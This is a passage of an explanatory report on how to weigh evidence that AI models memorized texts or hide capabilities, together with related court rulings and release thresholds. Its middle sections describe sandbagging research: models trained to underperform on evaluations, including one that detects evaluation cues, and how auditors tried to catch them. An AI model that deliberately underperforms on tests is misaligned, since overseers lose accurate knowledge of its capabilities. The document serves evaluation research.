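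A correct answer doesn't always show that the fact survived. Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, point out that a model can often deduce a forgotten fact from related ones. If it still knows that Anna is the sister of Ben's mother, it can work out that she is Ben's aunt. Deeb and Roger's definition applies only to answers that are practically impossible to guess. Someone worried about misuse would care about both remembered and deduced answers.

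If the held-out facts don't come back after retraining on the others, the held-out test gives some evidence that they were removed but can't prove it, because retraining that unlocks some facts may not unlock others. The test is also hard to use for skills such as programming, because a tester would have to divide the skill into independent parts, retrain the model on four-fifths of them and be sure that this taught it nothing about the rest.

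### Models built to withhold a skill

Failed unlearning can leave a model that has a dangerous skill but does badly on tests of it. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) lists this as one way sandbagging, or performing below one's ability on a test, could arise by accident. A dishonest developer could also train a model to sandbag, or a model might come to do it strategically.

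Password-locked models are useful for studying hidden skills because researchers can use the password to check whether a model has the skill. If a locked model scores much higher when they add the password, it had the skill all along, provided that the password contains no hint about the answers.

Le and colleagues compared several ways of recovering the skill from eleven locked models without using the password in the test prompts. Fine-tuning recovered 90% to 103% of the lost accuracy, where a figure above 100% means that the model did slightly better than it had with the password. Their own method, which adjusts the model's internal activity, recovered about as much. Adding random noise to the weights recovered at most 3%. They also tried their method on three locked models that Hofstätter and others had released from the Elicitation Game. It recovered 99% and 94% of the lost accuracy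 in two Mistral models but only 44% in one from Google's Gemma family.

Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks*, got rather different results on Mistral models from the same collection. Some of these are also "circuit-broken", meaning that further training has made the skill harder to recover. The table gives the percentage of questions answered correctly, where guessing would get about 25%:

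| Method | Locked base model | Locked chat model | Circuit-broken base model | Circuit-broken chat model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the start of the model's answer | 57.0 | 50.3 | 60.8 | 25.4 |
| Five solved examples in the prompt | 57.8 | 51.4 | 26.8 | 28.1 |
| Random noise in the weights | 15.6 | 15.5 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Full fine-tuning | 28.2 | 17.8 | 58.4 | 29.4 |
| Adjusting selected attention heads | 52.3 | 51.6 | 57.1 | 39.2 |

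Attention heads are the components that carry information between different parts of a text. No method was best for all four models. A tester who used only solved examples would have found the skill in both locked models but missed it in both circuit-broken ones.

Results can also vary between runs of the same method. When Niyigaba and colleagues simply instructed Qwen3-32B to underperform, full fine-tuning raised its average score on general exam questions to 63.6% over five runs, with a standard deviation of 19.3 points. A tester who fine-tuned only once could easily have got a score well below that average. Adjusting attention heads instead gave an average of 70.3%, with a standard deviation of 1.3 points.

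### The auditing games

In these experiments, the researchers knew which models were withholding something. Taylor and colleagues, most of them at AISI, tested whether people who weren't told could identify such models. A red team trained five models, two of them to underperform on some tests. The other three were benign, but the red team could give any model odd habits that might look suspicious, such as overusing double negatives.

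A blue team of three or four people then had 160 person-hours to find the sandbaggers by reading transcripts, trying prompts and measuring internal activity. They classified only one of the five models correctly, missing one of the two sandbaggers and wrongly flagging all three benign models. The models they flagged were, if anything, more likely to be benign than the one they didn't, but with five models that could easily be chance.

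In a second phase, the blue team had another 80 person-hours and could also train the models. They caught the sandbagger they had missed, but still classified only two of the five models correctly. Only one of the other four models was a sandbagger, so at least two of the three mistakes were about benign models.

Training was much better at removing sandbagging than at detecting it. Fine-tuning on a single solved example from the test restored full performance in every sandbagger. One example can't teach a subject, so a large rise in score shows that the model already had the skill. But some benign models improved too. Suppose half of them did. A rise would then be only twice as likely in a sandbagger as in a benign model, though a score that didn't rise would be good evidence that the model was honest.

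For a safety evaluation, it may not matter why the score rose. A developer can use the score after training to judge what a model can do, and Taylor and colleagues recommend training on examples from the test itself. Training on solved examples from other tests didn't work. That may explain why fine-tuning did so badly on the locked models in the table. Niyigaba and colleagues trained on exam questions from MMLU, but the locks covered hazardous knowledge.

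### Can internal evidence break the tie?

A sandbagger's answers can look just like those of an honest but weaker model. A tester with access to the weights can look for a difference in the activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes text. One way to do this is with a probe, a simple classifier trained to recognize a pattern in the activations. In the auditing game, probes correctly indicated deception in one sandbagger on many tests, and the blue team found them more useful than transcripts. The probes also gave false alarms on benign models with odd habits.

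Le and colleagues fitted a detector on school science questions and used it on hazardous-knowledge questions. It caught every case of sandbagging at a 5% false-positive rate, so a positive result had a likelihood ratio of 20. But an auditor doesn't know what kind of training or instruction might have made a suspect model sandbag. When the kind differed from the one used to fit the detector, the detector did slightly worse than chance on average, with results ranging from perfect to entirely wrong.

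The structural change that Niyigaba and colleagues found may be more general. They compared how closely the activity of attention heads varied together when a model answered honestly and when it followed an instruction to underperform. Connections within groups of heads were weaker under the instruction to underperform in all 16 combinations of four models and four ways of forming the groups. The smallest fall from this sandbagging was 0.31 percentage points, only slightly more than the change of up to 0.24 points from rewording the honest prompt.

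A probe that finds nothing is weak evidence that a model lacks the knowledge. Deeb and Roger note that probes recovered little from models unlearned with RMU, although others had extracted the information with jailbreaks, prompts that bypass a model's safeguards. The knowledge was still in the weights but not detectable in the activations probed.

Changing the activations can give much stronger evidence than reading them, because a successful change produces correct answers that anyone can check. In Le and colleagues' controls, an equally large adjustment in a random direction recovered almost nothing, and their own adjustment left the honest model's performance intact. The adjustment contains no information about individual questions, so the correct answers must come from knowledge the model already had. In Niyigaba and colleagues' experiments with instructed models, switching off attention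 heads also did little harm, lowering honest accuracy by at most 1.25 percentage points.

A failed attempt to recover a skill is much weaker evidence than a successful one. On Le and colleagues' own circuit-broken models, their adjustment recovered none of the gap and fine-tuning recovered at most 19%, although using the password showed that the skill was almost intact. The scoring method can also make an attempt look more successful than it was. On a circuit-broken model from the Elicitation Game, the adjustment seemed to recover 89% of the gap when they checked only which answer letter the model favoured. When the model wrote freely, recovery fell to 35% and much of the text was incoherent.

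The adjustment also needs an example of the model behaving honestly. A few recordings of a locked model's activity on harmless science questions, made with the password, were enough to recover about 90% of its hidden hazardous knowledge. Without the password, which an auditor facing a real sandbagger would not have, the figure was only about 28%.

All of these methods require access to the model's internals, and *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (2026) notes that anyone with the weights can already bring out hidden skills by fine-tuning. Internal evidence is therefore most useful as a second test that may succeed where fine-tuning fails. A tester who has only a chatbot's outputs cannot use fine-tuning or internal evidence.

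### Would an unprompted sandbagger look like these?

Many models built to hide a skill are too easy to detect because they score below chance. Each of Le and colleagues' eleven locked models lost at least 77 percentage points of accuracy without the password, so none can have scored above 23% on multiple-choice questions where guessing gets about 25%. The worst scored at most 2%. Random guessing on 100 four-option questions would produce a score that low about once in five billion tests. A model that is wrong so reliably must be able to identify the right answers. A tester could infer this from the scores alone, but not from a score that was low without being far below chance.

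In other respects, the models trained by Taylor and colleagues' red team may be harder to catch than a model that plans its sandbagging step by step. The red team trained underperformance directly into them, so they didn't have to reason about it in writing, where a monitor might notice. But a model that plans its sandbagging might also adapt to attempts to draw out the skill, which a password-locked model doesn't do. Taylor and colleagues warn that their success with a single example may not carry over.

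Le and colleagues came somewhat closer to the natural case with reinforcement learning. Without using a password, they rewarded a model for wrong answers when the prompt suggested an evaluation and for right answers otherwise. It learned to score 85% in ordinary use and 4% under evaluation, even when the evaluation cue used unfamiliar wording. Adjusting the model's internal activity recovered 99% of the gap between the two scores. For a version that wrote out its answers, however, in three of four runs the adjustment worked only if it also made the writing less fluent. Because the researchers chose the reward, the result doesn't show what would happen if a model developed the behaviour on its own. Niyigaba and colleagues cite experiments in which models underperformed without being told to, but nobody has tested these recovery methods on that kind of sandbagging.

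Nearly all of this work also uses questions with known answers. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) concerns models that hold back on safety work, for example by reporting a program's obvious flaws but leaving out the ones that are hard to find. A reviewer of such work usually has no answer key, so even after getting the model to report the missing flaws, the reviewer might not know whether it has reported them all.

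## How strong must the evidence be in court, in research and before a release?

How much evidence a decision needs depends on how much harm each kind of mistake would do and on who loses when the evidence is unclear. The same ten-word match might change the outcome of a lawsuit, fall far short of what a scientific paper needs, and give a hospital more than enough reason to delay releasing a model.

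### From costs to a likelihood ratio

Suppose someone has to decide whether to act on a hypothesis, such as "the model memorized this text" or "the model can help a novice make a weapon". Acting on a false hypothesis costs *C*₁, and failing to act on a true one costs *C*₂. If the hypothesis has probability *P*, acting costs (1 − *P*)*C*₁ on average and not acting costs *PC*₂. Acting is therefore the better choice when the odds in favour of the hypothesis are greater than *C*₁/*C*₂. By Bayes' rule those odds are the likelihood ratio times the prior odds, so the evidence is strong enough when

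$$LR > \frac{C_1}{C_2} \times \frac{1}{\text{prior odds}}$$

The table applies this to three decisions, with invented costs:

| Decision | *C*₁/*C*₂ | Ratio needed from prior odds of 1 to 4 | From 1 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awarding damages in a civil suit | 1 | 4 | 100 |
| Publishing a claim of memorization | 10 | 40 | 1,000 |
| Adding safeguards before a release | 1/100 | 0.04 | 1 |

In the Wikipedia experiment, reproducing a 10-token ending had a likelihood ratio of about 4.1 in favour of membership. If membership were the disputed fact and the prior odds were 1 to 4, that ratio would just meet the requirement in the first row, but it would be a tenth of what the second row requires.

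In the third row, the probability of a dangerous capability starts at 20%, and missing it is 100 times as bad as adding unnecessary safeguards. The developer should therefore add safeguards unless the evidence favours absence by more than 25 to 1. Ten failed attempts with a procedure that succeeds 30% of the time on capable models meet that threshold, favouring absence by 35 to 1. But if there is a 10% chance that the procedure doesn't work on this model at all, they favour absence by only 8 to 1. That lowers the probability of the capability to 3%, and the developer should still add the safeguards.

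Court rules have a similar effect, although courts don't do this calculation. In most US civil cases the plaintiff must show that a claim is more likely true than not, and loses if the evidence is evenly balanced. This standard makes sense if the two kinds of mistake are about equally bad. German civil judges must be personally convinced, to a degree of certainty that silences reasonable doubt in practical life without excluding it completely. That sounds stricter, though nobody has put a number on it.

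### Output evidence in American courts

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 and attached an exhibit with 100 examples of GPT-4 reproducing its articles. OpenAI replied that the newspaper had needed tens of thousands of attempts, had put parts of the articles in its prompts, and had broken the terms of use. According to *How courts should treat AI models' memorization of some content*, a post on the law blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World, OpenAI still disputes that the newspaper's prompting was a normal or permitted use of the product.

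The number of attempts hardly matters for deciding whether a model has memorized a text. Even if there were only two plausible choices at each token, 50,000 attempts would have about a one in 20 billion chance of producing a particular 50-token continuation by luck. Including the opening of an article in the prompt also can't supply the wording of its later paragraphs. But both objections matter a great deal for estimating how many readers would use ChatGPT instead of paying for the newspaper.

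In 2025 the judge refused to dismiss the claim about outputs, Lemley and Cooper report. The standard was low, because at this stage a US judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and asks only whether they make a plausible case. Another court had already dismissed the much broader claim that every output of a model trained on the plaintiffs' books infringes their copyright. According to the Authors Alliance's *The Big Amici Party in the OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation* (2026), the combined suits by authors and news publishers were still pending in November 2026.

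Lawyers have also tried to use general research on memorization in place of tests on their clients' works. *What my privacy papers (don't) have to say about copyright* (Carlini, 2025) describes two such cases. In one, programmers suing over GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, cited a study in which larger models memorized more. The study didn't persuade the judge because it didn't concern the plaintiffs' code and had found that Copilot rarely reproduced memorized code in ordinary use. The plaintiffs had also tried and failed to get Copilot to produce an identical copy of their code.

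In the other case, artists were suing the makers and users of the image generator Stable Diffusion. A defendant, DeviantArt, pointed out that Carlini's team had tested 350,000 training images and extracted near-copies of only 109. The judge wouldn't dismiss the claims on that basis, since the artists disputed what the sample showed. Carlini approves of both rulings, and they are consistent, because a study of other people's works is weak evidence about a plaintiff's work whichever side cites it.

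Carlini has also seen the 109 images divided by the wrong number. One legal filing compared them with the 175 million images the team had generated, a rate of about one in 1.6 million. But those included 500 images for each of 350,000 candidates, so the rate per candidate was about one in 3,200. Even that rate isn't an estimate for art in general, because the researchers were looking for private material such as faces and had chosen images that were heavily duplicated in the training data.

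The judge in *Kadrey v. Meta* had test results for the plaintiffs' own books. Even prompts designed to draw out the text had produced no more than about 50 words from any of them, which he considered too little to matter. In June 2025 he ruled that Meta's training was fair use, but stressed that the plaintiffs had presented too little evidence of harm to the market for their books, so another plaintiff with better evidence of such harm might win.

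Ta-Nehisi Coates was one of the plaintiffs, and Cooper and colleagues later found evidence that Llama 3.1 70B had memorized about 31% of his *We Were Eight Years in Power*. This is consistent with the tests in the lawsuit, because a model can be so unlikely to output memorized text that prompting doesn't reveal it, and the judge was interested in what the model could produce.

The strength of such evidence made no difference in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, decided the same week. The authors who sued didn't claim that Claude had given users infringing copies of their books. The judge assumed for the sake of argument that the models retained compressed copies and still held that the training was fair use. Ertan and colleagues point out that he relied on documents and admissions. Those documents also showed that Anthropic had downloaded pirated books, which the ruling didn't excuse. The company settled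 the piracy claims for $1.5 billion, and the Rio Times's *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026) dates the final approval to July 2026.

No US court has yet decided whether a model's weights are a copy of a book. Lemley and Cooper expect the answer to vary by model and work, so plaintiffs would need evidence about their own texts. They add that a developer might win even if the weights hold a copy. The copy might be a fair use, or a court might treat it as trivial because hardly anyone could extract it. The second argument would be a new use of an old doctrine, and they cite research showing that defendants who rely on that doctrine usually lose.

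*ChatGPT Is Eating the World* proposes the stricter rule that plaintiffs must prove memorization of a specific work by showing an infringing output. It cites *Guenther v. Armstrong Rubber* (1969), in which a man injured by an exploding tyre couldn't identify its maker. He relied on the probability that the defendant had made it, and the court said a verdict on that basis "would at best be a guess".

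The comparison works against a plaintiff who argues only that all models memorize something, because that gives the court a prior probability but no evidence about the book in question. It doesn't work against a plaintiff who has the model's weights and shows that the model assigns passages of the book far higher probabilities than matched passages that were not in its training data. That is evidence about a specific book, even if the model never outputs a page of it. The plaintiff would need an output only if suing over what users received.

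### Munich and London

The fullest ruling on whether a model holds copies comes from Germany. GEMA, which collects royalties for musicians, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine popular German songs, including "Atemlos" and "Über den Wolken". Its lawyers asked ChatGPT simple questions, such as what a song's lyrics were, and then asked for the chorus or a verse. They used GPT-4 and GPT-4o without web search. Some chats used custom assistants whose instructions described them as experts who knew all song lyrics.

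The Munich Regional Court's judgment *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (LG München I, 2025) records OpenAI's argument that almost none of the outputs were word-for-word copies and that most were "hallucinations", or invented text. The company also said that nobody could point to a set of data in the model that embodied the lyrics, and it denied that any general rule of experience would let a court infer storage from an output.

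The court ruled largely for GEMA in November 2025. It held that comparing the original lyrics with the output of a simple prompt can convince a judge that the model memorized them, and that the plaintiff needn't locate the text in the weights. According to the accounting firm PwC's *LG München*, the court ruled out coincidence because the lyrics were too long and complex.

This reasoning is sound for the longer outputs. The court treated it as established that the lyrics were in the training data, and neither a song title nor an instruction to be an expert could supply a verse. The inference is weaker for "Männer" and "36 Grad", where OpenAI said the model had reproduced only fragments. A simple control is to ask the model for the lyrics of songs released after its training and count how many lines match by chance.

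The simplicity of the prompts also affected who was responsible for the outputs. The court held OpenAI responsible because the questions hadn't provoked them, and said that responsibility could pass to a user who deliberately provoked an output. Someone who spends weeks finding a prompt that extracts a text may therefore have good evidence that the model memorized it, but a weaker claim against the developer over the output.

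The same court decided a case against the music generator Suno on 31 July 2026. Suno hadn't disputed training on the six songs at issue, which included "Daddy Cool" and "Forever Young". The law firm Morrison Foerster's *Munich Regional Court Finds Unlicensed AI Music Training Infringing* reports that the judges again inferred memorization from outputs on relatively simple prompts. Melodies are harder to compare than words, and the trade publication PPC Land describes the judges doing their own musicological analysis in a 143-page judgment. According to the latest reports, neither ruling is final. In August, Simmons & Simmons' *GEMA v Suno AI* (2026) described the OpenAI case as under appeal, and GEMA's lawyers at RAUE (2026) said on the day of the Suno judgment that the judgment could still change.

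A week before the first Munich ruling, the High Court in London rejected a similar-sounding claim by the picture agency Getty Images against Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion. Getty had dropped its claims about training and outputs because it accepted that there was no evidence of training in Britain, as Hogan Lovells' *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd* explains. It was left arguing that the model was an "infringing copy" brought into the country, so the two rulings do not reflect different views of the same evidence.

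The law firm Burges Salmon reports that Getty argued that an object can be an infringing copy without holding a copy. The judge disagreed. Because Getty didn't try to prove that the model stored its pictures, the ruling does little to help a developer facing a plaintiff who has extracted long passages, and it isn't a finding that image generators never memorize. Tobitt (2025) reports that Getty received permission to appeal in December 2025, and Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions* puts the hearing in November 2026.

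### Would an extraction study pass as expert evidence?

A US plaintiff who reaches trial will probably need an expert to explain what the outputs show. Under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, the party offering an expert must show that the testimony rests on sufficient data and reliable methods, and that the expert applied those methods reliably to the case. Since December 2023, the rule has explicitly required the judge to find that the testimony more likely than not meets these requirements before the jury hears it.

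In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1993), the Supreme Court suggested factors for judges to consider when assessing a scientific method: whether others can test it and have done so, whether it has been peer reviewed, what its known or potential error rate is, whether there are standards for using it, and whether other scientists accept it. No single factor is decisive, and judges have a lot of discretion.

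A conformal test would do well on error rates because the expert chooses the false-positive rate before scoring the text, and an opposing expert can repeat the calculation. It would be harder to show that the expert applied the method reliably. The 1.84% false-positive rate for 10-token matches comes from one model and Wikipedia entries, so a defendant would reasonably object to applying it to a thriller. The plaintiff would need control texts that resemble the book, and the jury should hear how closely they resemble it.

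The comparisons between whole books have no guaranteed error rate, so an expert should also report results at a much stricter threshold, as Cooper and colleagues did. A percentage based on pooled five-word matches would be much easier to challenge, because nobody has measured how many of those matches came from the summaries in the prompts.

Ertan and colleagues use *Daubert* to argue against membership tests, saying that a result isn't reliable if it changes when the developer paraphrases its data. But paraphrasing hides training and doesn't create false positives, so their argument is a better reason to exclude a negative result than a positive one.

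Some outputs may need very little statistical explanation. Carlini finds that people who struggle with an argument about entropy understand at once when an image generator, given the name Ann Graham Lotz, produces a photograph of her from its training data. A page of a novel reproduced word for word would have much the same effect on a jury. But intuition is unreliable for short matches. A list of 500 five-word matches may look damning to a juror who does not know how many a model would produce by chance.

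### When a missed leak is worse than a false claim

Researchers who study memorization generally consider a false claim of memorization worse than a missed case. Carlini prefers "a lower bound that's irrefutable" to a best estimate of the average. In the first study to extract training data from a large language model, the team manually checked 1,800 candidate texts by searching for each online, and confirmed that about 600 were memorized. They stopped there because they only needed to show that such leaks happen.

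This caution makes sense because other researchers build on published claims and plaintiffs cite them. A false claim may survive for years, whereas a later study can find a text that an earlier one missed. If a false claim does ten times as much harm as a missed text, the required likelihood ratio is ten times as high as it would be if the two were equally harmful.

The 600 texts are a lower bound on how much the model memorized, but some people have cited them as an estimate, as if it had memorized only 600 out of billions of training examples. A third of the texts the team checked were memorized, but that isn't the overall rate either, because the team had picked the texts most likely to be memorized.

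The convention also suits some decisions badly. Carlini's own example is a hospital that trains a model on patient records and then releases it. An attacker could query the model for someone's medical history. Suppose the hospital thinks the odds that the model has memorized a given record are 1 to 100, and that leaking the record would be 50 times as bad as a needless delay. A likelihood ratio of just over 2 would then justify holding the model back. If the hospital required the ratio of 1,000 in the second row of the table, it would release many models that leak.

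The hospital should still use controls. A model may complete "the patient was advised to return if symptoms" correctly without having memorized any patient's record, and a test that flags every such phrase has a ratio near 1. But the hospital can use a loose cutoff to decide which records to investigate, while a researcher can apply a strict one to the same scores before publishing.

The hospital also needs adversarial prompts because it cares about the worst case. Carlini's studies use prompts chosen to extract as much as possible, and they check the outputs strictly. They are therefore good evidence that leaks can happen, but a poor guide to how often ordinary users see them.

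### Before a release

Someone who sues a developer has to prove that the model did something. Before a release, the developer may instead have to show that the model lacks a dangerous capability, or else add safeguards. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections against theft of the weights and misuse for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It hadn't established that the model had reached the capability threshold that required these protections, but said it could no longer clearly rule this out, as it had for earlier models.

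In one of Anthropic's tests, people wrote plans for acquiring biological weapons. Those with only the internet scored 25% on average, and those who also had Claude Opus 4 scored 63%. A small trial of written plans can't show whether a novice would succeed in a laboratory. The result would be weak evidence for a published claim that the model makes such attacks feasible, but it was a good reason not to assume the model was harmless.

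To rule a capability out, Anthropic's policy at the time required testers to use a version of the model without safety training that might hide the capability, to have enough resources to stand in for realistic attackers, and to allow for improvements in elicitation before the next round of tests. In July 2025, OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as highly capable in biology, although it said it lacked definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe harm. Google DeepMind's framework uses early-warning tests with alert thresholds, which are meant to trigger a response before a model reaches a critical level of capability.

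The European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) offers developers a way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories agree to proceed with a model only if they determine that its systemic risks are acceptable, with a safety margin. Their testers must elicit the model's capabilities as well as realistic attackers could, and reduce the chance that it deliberately underperforms. California's SB 53, also from 2025, requires large developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks, but lets them choose the method.

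These rules describe the kind of testing a developer should do but set no limit on how often the tests may miss a capability. Two companies could follow the same rule, one using a procedure that finds 90% of hidden capabilities and the other using one that finds 10%, and reach opposite conclusions. A developer that says it has ruled out a capability should therefore publish how its procedure performed on positive controls.

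If there is a 10% chance that a procedure doesn't work on the target, repeating it can't strengthen the evidence beyond 10 to 1, which is short of the 25 to 1 in the third row. Adding a second procedure with the same chance of failing could raise the limit to 100 to 1, but only if the two are unlikely to fail for the same reason. Fine-tuning by an outside group might meet that condition, though different prompts written by the same team probably wouldn't.

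Reversing the burden also has drawbacks. Safeguards against biological misuse block some legitimate questions from students and scientists, and a developer that had to rule out every conceivable method of elicitation could never release anything. The 100 to 1 ratio is a judgment about how bad these outcomes are, and reasonable people will disagree about it. At present, the developer usually makes that judgment, runs most of the tests and decides whether the model has passed.

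### What to report

A tester could report a likelihood ratio, a certified error rate or a plain conclusion. A certified error rate is the easiest to defend, because a conformal test needs only texts from outside the training data. But two results with the same error rate can differ in strength as evidence. At a false-positive rate of about 0.1%, the Wikipedia test flagged roughly 2.7% of training passages when it scored 50-token endings and 1.2% when it scored 10-token ones, so the likelihood ratios in favour of membership are about 27 and 12. If the prior odds were 1 to 100, a flagged passage would have about a 20% chance of being training text in the first case and 10% in the second, both far lower than someone told only that the test is "99.9% reliable" would expect.

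A likelihood ratio compares how probable a test result is if the thing sought is present with how probable it is if the thing is absent. It leaves the judge, editor or regulator to set the prior odds and weigh the consequences of a mistake. To calculate the ratio, the tester must know how often the test succeeds when the thing is present, and an outsider seldom knows this for a commercial model. Lund and Iyer's objection that the ratio may depend on the expert's assumptions also applies.

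An expert who says "the model memorized this book" has already decided how much evidence is enough, perhaps for a different purpose from that of the court or company using the report. Most readers want a plain conclusion, and a court or company eventually has to reach one. The most useful report would state which decision its conclusion is for. It would also give the test's success rate when the model has the content or ability in question, the rate when it doesn't, and a range for the ratio of the two. If the tester can't estimate one of the rates, it is better to say so than to guess.

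None of these can be checked without certain details:

- **The model version**, including its safety training, filters, tools and decoding settings. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4 from ChatGPT in Germany at the end of April 2025, about six months before the Munich ruling, so nobody could simply repeat those chats. Testers should save full logs.
- **Every prompt tried**, along with how the tester chose it. A prompt that worked may have been the first or the ten-thousandth, and it may contain part of the answer.
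- **The number of samples**, counting failures, with separate totals for prompts and for responses to each prompt. The EU code asks developers for at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, which helps a reader see what the scores mean but is far too few to recalculate them.
- **The controls**, both negative and positive, with their results and the reasons for thinking they resemble the target.
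- **The scoring rule**, fixed before the test. It should say how long a match must be, how near-copies and refusals count, and what happens to unclear cases.
- **The cost** in money, computing and expert time. A lawyer needs this to argue about whether ordinary users could get the same text, and a safety evaluator needs it to compare the test with what an attacker could afford.

Some of this material can't be made public, such as a prompt that draws out instructions for a weapon or a leaked medical record. An independent examiner can inspect it in confidence and publish the counts, much as a court can seal an exhibit and still let the other side's expert see it.
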